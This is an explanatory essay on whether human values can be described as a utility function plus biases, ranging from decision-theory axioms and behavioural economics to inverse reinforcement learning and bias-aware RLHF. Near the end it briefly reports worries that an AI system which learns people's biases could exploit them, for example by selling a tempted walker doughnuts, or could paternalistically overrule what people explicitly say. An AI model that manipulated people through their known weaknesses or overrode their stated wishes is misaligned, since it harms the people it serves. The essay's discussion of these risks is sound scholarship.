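# Can human values be described as a utility function with biases? Telling a mistake from a different value

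## What it means to split a person into values and biases

Economists, psychologists and decision theorists often describe a person as a utility function plus a set of biases. The utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the person prefers the option with the highest expected number. The biases are systematic tendencies in judgement or choice that supposedly lead the person away from what they value. On this description, someone who overpays for a house or turns down a favourable bet either wanted that result or made a mistake. The description appeals to anyone who has to act on another person's behalf, because it would let them serve that person's wants without copying the person's mistakes. But it requires a rule for deciding whether each disposition is a value or a bias, and people disagree about the rule.

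Phil Goetz, a contributor to the discussion site LessWrong, illustrated the difficulty with several cases in *Human errors, human values* (2011). In the best known, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man into its path. Most people refuse, though many of them would flip a switch to divert the trolley onto a side track where it would kill one person instead. In 2009 two computer scientists published a logic program that reproduced the refusal. They attributed it to a moral principle, the doctrine of double effect, which permits harm as a foreseen side effect of a greater good but not as the means to it. Goetz thought they had gone to great trouble to cripple a reasoning system with human irrationality.

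His next case came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. Yudkowsky had argued that torturing one person for fifty years is better than putting a barely noticeable dust speck in the eye of each of 3^^^3 people, a number that takes more than seven trillion 3s to write as a tower of exponents. Most people choose the specks. Some of them defended the choice by saying that, under human values, very small harms count as zero, and Yudkowsky answered that rounding them down to zero was an error.

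The third example is punishment. In an earlier post, *Crime and punishment*, Goetz claimed that people want criminals to suffer even when a painless, cheaper method would prevent the crime, and that most would be upset if a prisoner could go in on Friday and come out reformed on Sunday. Most of his readers called the wish to punish an error, arguing that it evolved to reduce crime and that reasoning can now reduce crime better. Goetz replied that the same argument would make it an error to want sex without wanting children, yet hardly anyone wants to be rid of that desire.

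He concluded that there is no point in trying to build artificial intelligences that encode human values until somebody has a general procedure for telling a value from an error.

### Means and ends

A third possibility is that the refusal to push the large man is a sensible means to fewer deaths, rather than a mistake or something people value for its own sake. One commenter argued that people who believe a killing will serve the greater good are usually wrong, and that in a real emergency the would-be rescuer might end up in a scuffle with the man, or push him a second too late and kill him for nothing. Others in the thread made a similar argument about a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. They said that if surgeons did such things, people would stay away from hospitals and more of them would die.

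A final value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something they want because of what it leads to. Yudkowsky, who says "terminal" for "final", put the distinction into mathematical form in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007). Suppose your sister has pneumonia. You assign utility 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and you believe that she has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Giving penicillin therefore has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3, so you want to give it to her. If someone then convinces you that penicillin causes pneumonia, you stop wanting to give it to her, although you still assign 1 to her living and 0 to her dying. In this simple model, a change in beliefs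 about the facts can change instrumental values but not final ones.

English uses the word "want" both for things people value in themselves and for things they value as a means to something else, and Yudkowsky suspects that the two feel alike to the person who wants them. Two people who disagree about a gun ban may both want less crime and differ only on whether the ban would reduce it. Even less crime is probably a means, since people mind crime because of the deaths and misery it causes. He considers tracing a want back to its source error-prone, because people do not store a record of where their values came from.

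The punishment case shows how easy it is to mistake a means for a final value. In Goetz's weekend prison, the prisoner is reformed, but people may still want to punish him to deter others. As a commenter on *Crime and punishment* pointed out, deterrence requires a society to guarantee in advance that offenders will suffer, and to keep that guarantee even when a particular offender is no longer dangerous. Goetz accepted the point and amended his post. To isolate a final value, one has to imagine a punishment that reforms nobody and that no potential offender will ever hear of, and then ask whether people still want it. If they do, as many probably would, one can then ask whether that want is an error.

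### What a utility function is

The penicillin example used numbers for utilities without any basis for them. Nobody has observed a utility, so the claim that a person has a utility function needs a justification. The standard one is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) introduces it with an example in which you prefer a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This ranking doesn't show whether Bangkok is nearly as good as Cardiff or barely better than Amsterdam. To measure that, someone offers you a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and raises the chance of Cardiff until you like the lottery exactly as much as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff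 is 1.

This procedure takes for granted that you judge lotteries by their expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern removed the assumption by starting from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences alone:

- Completeness: faced with any two options, you prefer one of them or you are indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if you like Bangkok at least as much as Amsterdam, and Cardiff at least as much as Bangkok, then you like Cardiff at least as much as Amsterdam.
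- Continuity: if one option falls between two others in your ranking, then some lottery between the better and the worse is exactly as good to you as the one in the middle.
- Independence: if you like one option at least as much as another, you still do when someone mixes each of them with the same chance of the same third thing. What two gambles have in common should not affect your choice between them.

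They proved that a person's preferences satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function from outcomes to numbers whose expected value always matches how the person ranks lotteries. The function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally well get 1, 4 and 5, just as a temperature can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

The theorem shows that a certain pattern of preferences can be represented by a utility function, not that a quantity called utility exists in anyone's head. As Encyclopedia.com's entry *Decision Theory* puts it, rational decision makers "merely act as if" they maximise expected utility. They might act this way out of habit or by following rules of thumb, without having the concept of utility. Academian, writing on LessWrong in *VNM expected utility theory* (2010), stressed that the function describes a person's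 decisions and not their well-being, and that because its scale is arbitrary, one person's utilities can't be added to another's without some further convention. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck gets no happiness from his survival, but her utility function can still rank "he lives and I die" above "I live and he dies". The philosopher Lara Buchak notes in her handbook chapter, also titled *Decision Theory*, that the components of such theorems can be interpreted in several ways, so a writer who says that people "have" a utility function may mean only what the mathematics supports or a good deal more.

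Real people do not clearly satisfy the axioms, and some philosophers doubt that they should. Completeness requires everyone to be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people living to sixty, a demand the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as less than compelling. Continuity implies that you would accept some tiny risk of death for ten dollars. People do this when they cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, although the idea sounds absurd at first. The best-known challenge to independence is a pair of lottery choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

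### The argument for coherence

The usual argument that people's preferences should obey such conditions is the money pump, which goes back at least to a 1955 paper by Donald Davidson and colleagues. Suppose someone violates transitivity by preferring Bangkok to Amsterdam, Cardiff to Bangkok, and Amsterdam to Cardiff. She holds a ticket to Amsterdam. A dealer offers to swap it for a ticket to Bangkok, then to swap that for one to Cardiff, and she accepts both times. The dealer then offers her the Amsterdam ticket in exchange for the Cardiff ticket plus ten dollars. If she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff strongly enough, she pays, and she is back where she began with ten dollars less. She has followed her own preferences at every step and reached a position she herself considers worse, and the dealer can start again.

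This argument does not identify which preference is the mistake. The traveller could make her preferences consistent by giving up any one of the three, and her losses don't show which one she should give up. She could also object that she liked every trade when she made it, and ask why the overall loss should count for more than the separate gains. A bigger limit is that people can coherently hold most of the attitudes in Goetz's cases. Decision theorists generally let the description of an outcome include whatever matters to the person, so "one man dies because I pushed him" can be a different outcome from "one man dies because I flipped a switch". Someone who always ranks the first below "five people die" need never lose money to a dealer, so if refusing to push is an error, the error is not incoherence.

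Checking for coherence slightly weakens the case for preferring the dust specks to the torture. A commenter on *Human errors, human values* imagined a procedure that removes a speck from your eye but has a 1 in 3^^^3 chance of injuring you as badly as fifty years of torture. Most people would accept a risk that small, which is far below anything they notice in daily life. Yet if 3^^^3 people accept it, the expected number of victims is one. Anyone who would take the procedure, and would let everyone else take it, seems to have accepted one torture to spare a vast number of people a speck. They could still reject the original torture by distinguishing between running a risk yourself and choosing another person to suffer for certain. Whether that difference matters is again a question about values.

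### One plain bias and one that only looks like one

Some cases are much easier, such as anchoring, in which a number that a person has just seen pulls their estimate towards it, even when they know the number is irrelevant. In an experiment from the early 1970s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimate what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65. Nearly everyone calls this a bias, because no one wants their estimates to be close to the last number they saw, and people who learn that the wheel influenced their answer don't defend the answer.

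Other behaviour looks like a bias but may not be one. For example, an agent might want paperclips, with utility equal to the square root of the number it has. It can take a guaranteed number of paperclips or a gamble that yields 9 or 25 with equal chance.

| Option | Expected paperclips | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 16.5 for certain | 16.5 | 4.06 |
| Even chance of 9 or 25 | 17 | 4 |
| 16 for certain | 16 | 4 |

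The gamble's expected utility is half of 3 plus half of 5, or 4. The certain 16.5 paperclips have a utility of √16.5, about 4.06, so the agent takes them and gives up half a paperclip on average. This choice exactly maximises its utility function, which curves so that each paperclip from 16 to 25 adds less utility than each one from 9 to 16. An onlooker who assumed that every paperclip matters equally would mistake this for an irrational fear of risk. Academian makes the same point about money: refusing to risk $100 for a 10 per cent chance of $1,000 may only mean that the first hundred dollars matter a lot to you.

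A slightly different agent has the same square-root utility but strictly prefers a certain 16 paperclips to the gamble, though both are worth 4. If its preferences shift gradually with the odds, it will also turn down some gambles that are a little better than this one, perhaps one with a 51 per cent chance of 25, which is worth 4.02. Turning those down means accepting less by its own standard, so "bias" is the right word. But an onlooker who saw only the choice of 16 could explain it without any bias, by supposing that the agent raises the number of paperclips to the power 0.499 instead of 0.5. That function makes a certain 16 slightly better than the gamble. Calling the choice biased therefore requires knowing the utility function beforehand.

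Economists have often worked with revealed preference, which is a preference read off from what a person chooses. In the strict version, a preference is just a disposition to choose. Completeness then holds automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. But this version leaves no room for mistakes about what one prefers, so whatever a buyer influenced by anchoring pays is what the thing was worth to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices and can therefore differ from them. This view allows for bias, but it requires some evidence of the judgement besides the choice.

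### Three questions and four kinds of mistake

Arguments about values and biases often conflate three questions that have separate answers. The first is whether the split exists, in the sense that something in a person corresponds to the utility function and something else to the errors. The second is whether anyone could discover the split, if it exists, from choices, testimony or the workings of the brain. The third is what standard makes a disposition a mistake rather than something else the person wants. For example, someone could hold that the split is real but that no amount of observation would reveal it. It is also possible to deny that people contain anything like a utility function and still have a standard for mistakes, such as what a person would disown after careful thought.

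Goetz asked for a procedure, which sounds like the question of discovery, but his own suggestion answered the question about standards. He thought that before looking for a procedure, people would have to agree that only utilitarian ethics is valid and agree on how to add up utilities across persons. Commenters objected that this assumes what is in dispute. If only total welfare counts, refusing to push is an error by definition. One commenter instead proposed consistency between cases that are exactly alike. If people answered differently when the trolley was a subway car, the difference would have to be an error. But the same commenter saw that this standard depends on which cases count as alike. Utilitarians treat the switch and the push as the same case and give up the intuition that they differ, while a believer in double effect denies that they are the same.

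There are also different kinds of mistake. A slip is a failure to carry out what you had decided, as when you reach for the penicillin and pick up the wrong bottle. A second kind is a false belief, such as that penicillin causes pneumonia. A third is reasoning badly from correct information, as most people do when they work out the chance of cancer from a positive test and forget how many healthy people also test positive. Anchoring is also an error of reasoning. A philosophical error, if there is such a thing, is a mistake about which considerations matter or how much. It can persist even when a person knows all the facts and draws every inference correctly. Giving weight to the difference between killing as a means and killing as a side effect is an error of this kind if Goetz is right, and ignoring that difference is one if the defenders of double effect are right.

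Slips, false beliefs and bad inferences don't change a person's aims, so we can use those aims to judge whether the person made a mistake. For example, if you wanted your sister to live, giving her the wrong bottle was a mistake. With a philosophical error, the aims themselves are in question, so we need a different standard.

Goetz's cases are hard partly because it is unclear what kind of mistake they would be. The wish to punish may rest on a false belief about how well punishment deters. Choosing the specks over the torture may be a failure of reasoning, caused by an inability to grasp how large 3^^^3 is, or it may come from a sense that it is unfair for one person to bear so much, which could be a value. Asking people does not settle whether a judgement reflects a mistake or a value. One commenter described deciding at once that the torture was unacceptable, adjusting a utility function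 until it gave that answer, and then being appalled because this felt like rationalising. It might have been, but someone working out what they cared about, starting from the judgement they were surest of, would have gone through the same steps.

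## The view that people have a utility function and act on it with errors

One answer to Goetz is that people do have a utility function, separate from their errors. They mostly try to act on it, and they fail in regular ways that an observer can learn. On this view, a buyer who sees a high asking price and then overpays has a true valuation of the house, and anchoring has pulled the offer above it. Many economists and machine-learning researchers start from this assumption.

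Part of the view's appeal is that it predicts behaviour. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, had people play a game in which one player chooses between two options, each with a payoff for her and one for a stranger who has no say. They described each chooser by a utility function with separate weights for her own payoff, the stranger's payoff and the gap between the two, plus some randomness in the choice. Most people put a positive weight on the stranger's payoff and about nine times as much on their own. Participants also predicted one another's choices. In the model that best matched these predictions, they start with a rough idea of the other player's weights and revise it after each choice. The researchers picked their function from 526 candidates for how well it fitted, and they don't claim that the brain carries out the model's calculations. Their result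 supports using a utility function to summarise what people do, but doesn't establish whether anything in the brain corresponds to it.

This view also explains why people want help with their own choices. If choices always expressed what people wanted, nobody would need a reminder to take their pills. In *'Better Off, As Judged By Themselves'*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2017) describes Luke, who has heart disease, sometimes forgets his medication and is very glad of his doctor's text messages. Edna, a professor, thinks her university's retirement plan is a great idea but never gets around to joining it, and is pleased when the university enrols her automatically. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70 per cent said they had a self-control issue and 22 per cent disagreed. He calls the survey preliminary, and his question began by stating that many people believe they have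 such an issue, which may have encouraged some to agree. Nielsen's *When Choices Are Mistakes* also reports laboratory evidence that many people who say they want to follow a rule of choice, and then break it, revise their choice when they get the chance.

Finally, an adviser who separates a person's utility function from their errors can serve the person without copying the errors. A navigation device that learned only from a driver's habits would reproduce her wrong turns. Actual devices let her choose the destination and only suggest a better way to get there. Sunstein calls this paternalism about means, not ends.

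### "As judged by themselves"

Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler turned this idea into a standard for public policy in their book *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are presented, for example through a reminder, a warning or a default, but leaves people free to choose any of the options. Except for nudges that protect third parties, nudges should make choosers "better off, as judged by themselves".

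The standard gives a clear answer for Luke and Edna, who knew beforehand what they wanted. It also covers Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started. When the government puts graphic pictures of lung disease on cigarette packets, he can't bear to look at them, and he quits. Thaler and Sunstein think of someone like Ted as a planner and a doer in one person, and the pictures help the planner. If Ted welcomes the pictures both before and after he quits, nobody has to impose an outside opinion about whether the planner or the doer is right.

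In a harder case, Mary's health insurance starts her on a cheap plan with thin coverage, and she likes it and doesn't want to switch. If it had started her on an expensive plan with generous coverage, she would have liked that one and stayed on it. She judges herself better off with whichever plan she gets. Sunstein accepts that the standard can't settle which plan is better, although it would still rule out a plan that she disliked. He suggests asking directly which plan is better for her welfare, or looking at what informed people pick when they have to choose actively. With either method, the planner no longer relies on Mary's own judgement.

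In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'*, a reply to Sunstein, Robert Sugden (2017) argues that *Nudge* switches between two readings of the "as judged by themselves" standard, and that it would have been less persuasive if it had kept to either one. One reading covers people who admit to a self-control problem. The other appeals to the preferences people would show if they were free of error, and Sugden doubts that an inner rational agent with such preferences exists. Sunstein replies that he and Thaler embrace a mild form of paternalism, and that the standard was meant to limit it, not to clear them of it.

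### Reading preferences off mistaken choices

The standard works best when people know about their own mistakes, but someone who thinks a coin is due to land tails doesn't know she is making one. For such cases, Köszegi and Rabin (2008) return to people's choices in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*. They argue that behaviour can reveal preferences even when it fails to satisfy them. They were replying to many economists who feared that if choices can be mistaken, they no longer show what anyone wants.

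Their method starts with a bet in which the person's preference is obvious, so that her choice reveals what she believes. Suppose a fair coin has just landed heads six times. A correct bet on tails gives her a 0.45 chance of winning a dollar, and a correct bet on heads gives her a 0.55 chance. She bets on tails. As long as she likes money and doesn't care about the coin for its own sake, she must think the chance of tails is more than 55 per cent. After six tails in a row, she bets on heads. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one result the other is due.

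Knowing about this mistake helps an observer interpret choices in which the preference is not obvious. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, a paper by the same two economists, gives an example with fruit. After three heads, a person chooses a gamble that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. After three tails, she makes the mirror-image choice. She seems to prefer less fruit to more for no reason if the observer ignores the gambler's fallacy, but an observer who allows for it can see that she likes oranges better, because she gives up a piece of fruit to have oranges on the side she thinks is due.

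The same knowledge would help an adviser. Suppose that after three heads, the person has to choose between a gamble that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails and one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. She takes the second, worth $102.50 on average, because she expects tails. With a new coin she would not expect tails, so if the gambles paid $120 on heads and $89 on tails, or $84 on heads and $120 on tails, she would take the better one, worth $104.50 on average. An adviser who wants her to have more money should therefore offer her the new coin's gambles, even though each pays $1 less on one outcome.

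One could still argue that she simply enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads and isn't mistaken. Köszegi and Rabin call such preferences wacky but admit that choices can't disprove them. They reply that every economist relies on assumptions that choices can't test. For example, someone who always chooses cake over a painful death might still be happiest if death were forced on her with no alternative. Her choices can't rule this out, because she always has an alternative when she chooses. Economists rule it out by common sense, and Köszegi and Rabin want to rule out odd preferences about coin flips the same way.

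This is a good reply to economists who claim to learn about welfare from choices alone. It helps less with the wish to punish, or with the refusal to push a man in front of a trolley. Almost everyone agrees that people want money whichever way a coin lands, but Goetz's cases have no equally obvious preference to start from. AI researchers have since proved that values cannot be inferred from behaviour without such assumptions.

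### Noisy choice

Anyone who wants to work back from choices to a utility function needs an error model, which states how a person's choices depart from what would serve that function best. The simplest treats errors as random noise. It makes the probability of each action proportional to an exponential of its expected utility:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

Dividing each of these quantities by their sum over all available actions gives the probability of each action. Researchers call this rule softmax or Boltzmann rationality, and they call β the rationality parameter. In Yudkowsky's penicillin example, giving the drug had an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3. A person with β = 0 ignores utility and gives the drug half the time. With β = 1 she gives it about 65 per cent of the time, and with β = 10 more than 99 per cent. As β grows without limit, the probability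 that she takes the best action approaches 1.

The formula fits the common observation that people choose the worse option more often when two options are close in value than when one is much better. It can also describe someone who is improving. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how an observer can infer the preferences of a person who is still learning to act well. In one of its models, the learner's behaviour settles over time into the best version of this noisy rule. The paper proves guarantees for some inference methods and shows that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

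But noise can't describe an error that always goes the same way. For any positive β, the better of two options is also the more likely one, so under this model a person who usually chooses an option must prefer it. If a woman smokes every day, wishes she could quit and regrets each cigarette, an observer who uses the model will conclude that she wants to smoke.

### Present bias

Economists often explain such behaviour by present bias. The economist David Laibson (2018) gives the standard formula, in which a person adds up present and future utility but multiplies all of the future by one factor below 1. With b for the factor (economists usually write β, which has nothing to do with the rationality parameter), and leaving out any ordinary discounting, the formula is:

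Value now = utility today + b × (utility tomorrow + utility the day after + ...)

Suppose a task lowers a person's utility by 6 units on Tuesday and raises it by 8 on Wednesday, and b is 0.5. On Monday both the loss and the gain lie in the future, so she halves both and plans to do the task. On Tuesday she feels the loss in full but still halves the gain, so she refuses. A steady discounter, who multiplies utility by 0.5 for each day of delay, also refuses on Tuesday, but he never planned to do the task.

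| When the person judges | Present-biased person | Steady discounter |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1 | 0.5 × (−6) + 0.25 × 8 = −1 |
| Tuesday | −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 | −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2 |

An observer who saw only what these two people did on Tuesday could not tell them apart. They can be told apart by the change of mind, which a steady discounter would not have, because a steady discounter always gives Wednesday half the weight of Tuesday, however far away both days are.

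We can estimate the factor b by comparing what a person plans to do with what she does. In one of Laibson's examples, a person chooses how much effort e to make, which lowers her utility by ½e² immediately and raises it by e later. In advance, she wants to maximise b × (e − ½e²), so she plans an effort of 1. When the moment comes, she maximises b × e − ½e², so her effort is only b. If b is 0.5, she does half of what she planned.

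A person who never departs from her plans may still give extra weight to the present. Ericson and Laibson treat present bias as one of a larger family of preferences that favour immediate experience, and people with some of these preferences neither change their minds nor wish to bind themselves in advance.

### Whether the plan or the refusal is the mistake

Someone who separates values from biases can say that the task is really worth −6 + 8 = +2 to the person, that the factor of 0.5 is her bias, and that she makes a mistake when she refuses. This interpretation requires a further assumption, because one could just as well say that her refusal on Tuesday expresses her values and that she made an error on Monday because the effort still seemed remote.

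The economist Douglas Bernheim (2016), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, objects to taking either side on this evidence. He imagines a woman who drinks wine at a party and says she wishes she could stop drinking so much. If she means it, she would commit to soda beforehand, given the chance. For Bernheim this shows only that her choices are inconsistent, which behavioural economists already know. He also complains that common definitions of a mistake are circular, because economists identify mistakes by their conflict with true preferences and then infer true preferences from the choices that are not mistaken. In his view, research discredits a choice only when it shows that the person misunderstood how the options lead to outcomes. The person who refuses the task on Tuesday may fully understand that it has a burden of 6 and a benefit of 8, and if so, she is not mistaken by that standard.

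Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a rule for ranking options that doesn't use true preferences. One option is better for a person than another only if she never chooses the other when both are available. In the task example, she plans on Monday to do the task whenever it pays more than 6, but on Tuesday she does it only if it pays more than 12. If both days' choices count, doing the task is better for her than not doing it when it pays more than 12, and worse when it pays less than 6. The rule gives no answer for pay between 6 and 12.

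This approach avoids what Bernheim calls potentially unverifiable assumptions about people's underlying objectives. But it can't guide Norma, who is asking for help because her choices conflict. Ted wanted to quit beforehand and was glad afterwards, which gives an adviser a little more evidence than the task does. His gladness is weaker evidence than it looks, because a nudge can create the approval people later express, as the default did for Mary.

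Some of what people call weakness of will also involves a false belief. Köszegi and Rabin describe a person who bets that she will exercise and then always watches television. If asked in advance, she would choose to have exercise as her only option. She keeps losing her bets, so nearly everyone can agree that her forecasts are mistaken, but it doesn't follow that watching television is also a mistake.

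Köszegi and Rabin give an example in which two models of error explain the same behaviour but lead to opposite recommendations. A pregnant woman expects and wants to give birth without anaesthetic, but in labour she asks for it. She may have a self-control problem, in which case the best policy is to hold her to her plan. Or she may have projection bias, the tendency to underestimate how much one's preferences will change when circumstances do. In that case, she did not appreciate beforehand how bad the pain would be, and she really wants the anaesthetic.

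The two economists think researchers can separate such theories by finding other situations where their predictions differ. There is some evidence for projection bias. In a 2002 study the economists cite, Louis Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts to put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Those who were not craving priced it significantly lower than those who were, although all of them were choosing for the same future situation and knew it well. This suggests that people who plan in a calm state can misjudge how they will feel later, so an adviser who always sided with such plans would sometimes enforce a misjudgment.

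### The walker and the doughnut shop

Machine learning researchers face the same problem when they want a computer to infer what someone values. The usual method, inverse reinforcement learning, searches for a utility function that would make the person's behaviour nearly optimal and generally treats the remaining errors as noise. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) also models errors caused by false beliefs and a form of present bias.

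Their agents make noisy choices and multiply utility that lies d steps ahead by 1/(1 + kd), where k sets the strength of the discounting. Unlike the single factor in the task example, this hyperbolic factor keeps falling as the delay grows, but it produces the same changes of mind. With k = 1 and time in days, a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to her now. She prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30, but when the thirtieth day arrives, she wants the $100.

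Evans and colleagues imagined people walking through a small town to find lunch. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but she passes a doughnut shop and goes in. This is hard to explain if she wanted doughnuts all along, because another branch was closer to where she started. The researchers call her naive because she doesn't foresee that she will change her mind when the doughnuts are near. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, meaning that she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

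To infer a walker's preferences, the program starts with many possible agents, each with its own utilities, beliefs, discounting and level of noise. It calculates how likely each agent would have been to take the observed route and raises or lowers that agent's probability accordingly. The only explanations for Alice's route that remain plausible are that her choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the doughnuts, because she set off towards it, but not much more, because she didn't walk past the shop.

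The researchers then compared the program with human judges. In one experiment, 120 people knew that the walker was familiar with the restaurants and had seen the walker go to the café twice before. They rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, the judges had no such background and wrote their own explanations. They often suggested that the walker did not know about the closer doughnut shop or liked the other branch better. The program also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation explains the route only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

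In the last experiment, 50 people saw a walker make three trips. The walker ate at the doughnut shop on the first and third trips and took Beth's roundabout route to the café on the second. The program gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the people thought so too. A program that did not account for present bias inferred that the walker preferred doughnuts.

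The match with human judgement in this last experiment is weaker than it may seem. The paper's margin of error for the 54 per cent is 7 points either way, so an even split is within range, and nearly half the judges gave the answer that counting visits would give. The program's figure is also its confidence in one answer, while the human figure is the share of people who gave that answer, so the two could be close by chance. Agreement with human judges could show at most that the program interprets such stories as people do. Evans and colleagues define the walker's preference as her utility before discounting, so the program treats her plan as her true preference by assumption. They acknowledge that human judgement is a limited standard and list finding alternatives as a priority.

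Evans was cautious about how far the method could go. In an interview with Davey (2018), in *Cognitive Biases and AI Value Alignment*, he described someone who has promised to clean the house but can't resist a last-minute invitation to a party. Giving in might be a bias, or the person might value living for the moment. Davey reports that Evans thought it difficult or even impossible in general to tell the two apart.

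Learning people's errors successfully also carries a danger. A system that knows about Alice's weakness could send her by Beth's route or sell her doughnuts. Stuart Armstrong (2022), in *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases*, worries that AI systems trained on behaviour will mistake irrationality for values and then optimise for it. But he thinks a system that knows which tendencies are irrational can exploit people without giving them anything they value. He would rather have AI systems learn preferences directly than learn biases first and deduce preferences from behaviour.

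### Giving less weight to biased feedback

Developers of language models use the noisy-choice formula on a large scale, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers they prefer. The language model then learns to produce answers with high scores. The probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

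P(A over B) = logistic(β × (score of A − score of B))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, and the formula is the noisy-choice rule for two options. Developers usually keep β the same for every comparison, in effect assuming that people are equally reliable on every question. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary between comparisons.

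They ask another language model, the judge, to estimate the probability D that a preference reflects a cognitive bias. They then set β to logistic(k × (θ − D)), where θ is a threshold and k controls how sharply β falls around it. In their larger experiment k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a comparison with D = 0.3 got a β of about 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 got about 0.05. The judge's estimate depends on the answer the person chose as well as the question. For example, many people who read about Linda, a politically active philosophy graduate, say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Someone who answers correctly gives especially useful feedback and keeps a high β.

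Horter and colleagues simulated the human feedback by taking test questions about known biases, pairing a correct answer with a biased one, and labelling the biased answer as preferred in three comparisons out of four. With any fixed β, the reward model fits the majority of labels by scoring the biased answer higher, and β changes only the size of the gap between the scores. With a separate β for each comparison, one correct label can outweigh three biased ones if its β is more than three times theirs.

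In the larger experiment, the language model trained with the varying β answered correctly 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 42.4 per cent before this training and about 1.8 per cent for versions trained with a fixed β. When five labels in six were biased, the model trained with the varying β was still correct 53.5 per cent of the time. On a test with only 21 questions, training with the varying β clearly beat training with a fixed β, but its gain of 8.3 points over the model before this training was not statistically significant.

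The results depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. For biases on which the judge was right more than 85 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 points compared with a fixed β. For the four biases on which it was right less than 55 per cent of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point. The researchers also used correct answers to choose k and θ, and in the larger experiment they used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct the judge's systematic errors. So the method needs somebody who already knows which answers are biased in at least a sample.

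Probability theory shows which answer to the Linda question is wrong. Horter and colleagues assume that people have true preferences which bias can hide, and they warn that letting a language model overrule what people explicitly say risks paternalism. They defend their method by arguing that it reinterprets feedback only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. That defence would not cover a comparison between a harsh and a lenient answer about how to treat a criminal, because people disagree about which answer, if either, is biased.

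## The view that behaviour alone cannot separate values from errors

Every method in the last section began with an assumption about people's mistakes. Köszegi and Rabin assumed that people don't care about coin flips for their own sake, and Evans and colleagues assumed that a walker's plan showed her true preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that an observer can't learn both values and errors from behaviour without assuming something about one or the other. However much the observer knows about what a person does, any set of values will fit it if the right errors are assumed, and preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

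### The woman who always takes cake

The argument uses four terms. A policy is an account of what a person would do in every situation. A reward function, which serves as the utility function here, gives a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. A planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all of the person's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function form a compatible pair if the planner turns that reward function into the policy the person actually follows.

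Suppose a waiter offers a woman cake every day and she always takes it. At least four pairs are compatible with her policy:

| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Taking cake is worth 1, refusing it 0 | She picks the action with the highest reward |
| Taking cake is worth −1, refusing it 0 | She picks the action with the lowest reward |
| Both are worth 0 | She takes cake whatever the rewards are |
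| Cake gives 0.6 today and costs 0.8 in health later | She halves everything that lies in the future |

The first pair describes a rational cake-lover and the second a perfectly anti-rational cake-hater. In the third, she wants nothing and takes cake anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann call pairs like these three degenerate. The fourth is an explanation a friend might give. Present bias makes cake seem worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to her, although by her own values it is worth −0.2.

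More observation cannot favour one compatible pair over another. If the woman refused stale cake, as a cake-lover would, the cake-hater's reward function could give −1 to that refusal as well, and the third planner could include a rule to refuse stale cake. The proof assumes that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise, and every compatible pair predicts the same actions in all of those situations.

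The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy is enough to prove this. An observer could therefore claim that the woman's only wish is to learn the trumpet, and that she is hopeless at pursuing it.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities. One is the arbitrary choice of a reward function's zero and unit, which doesn't affect which actions are best. The other arises when two reward functions make the same actions best in one environment but different actions best in another. An observer can tell these functions apart by watching a rational person in more environments. The new ambiguity arises because the person may not be rational, and watching them in more environments doesn't remove it.

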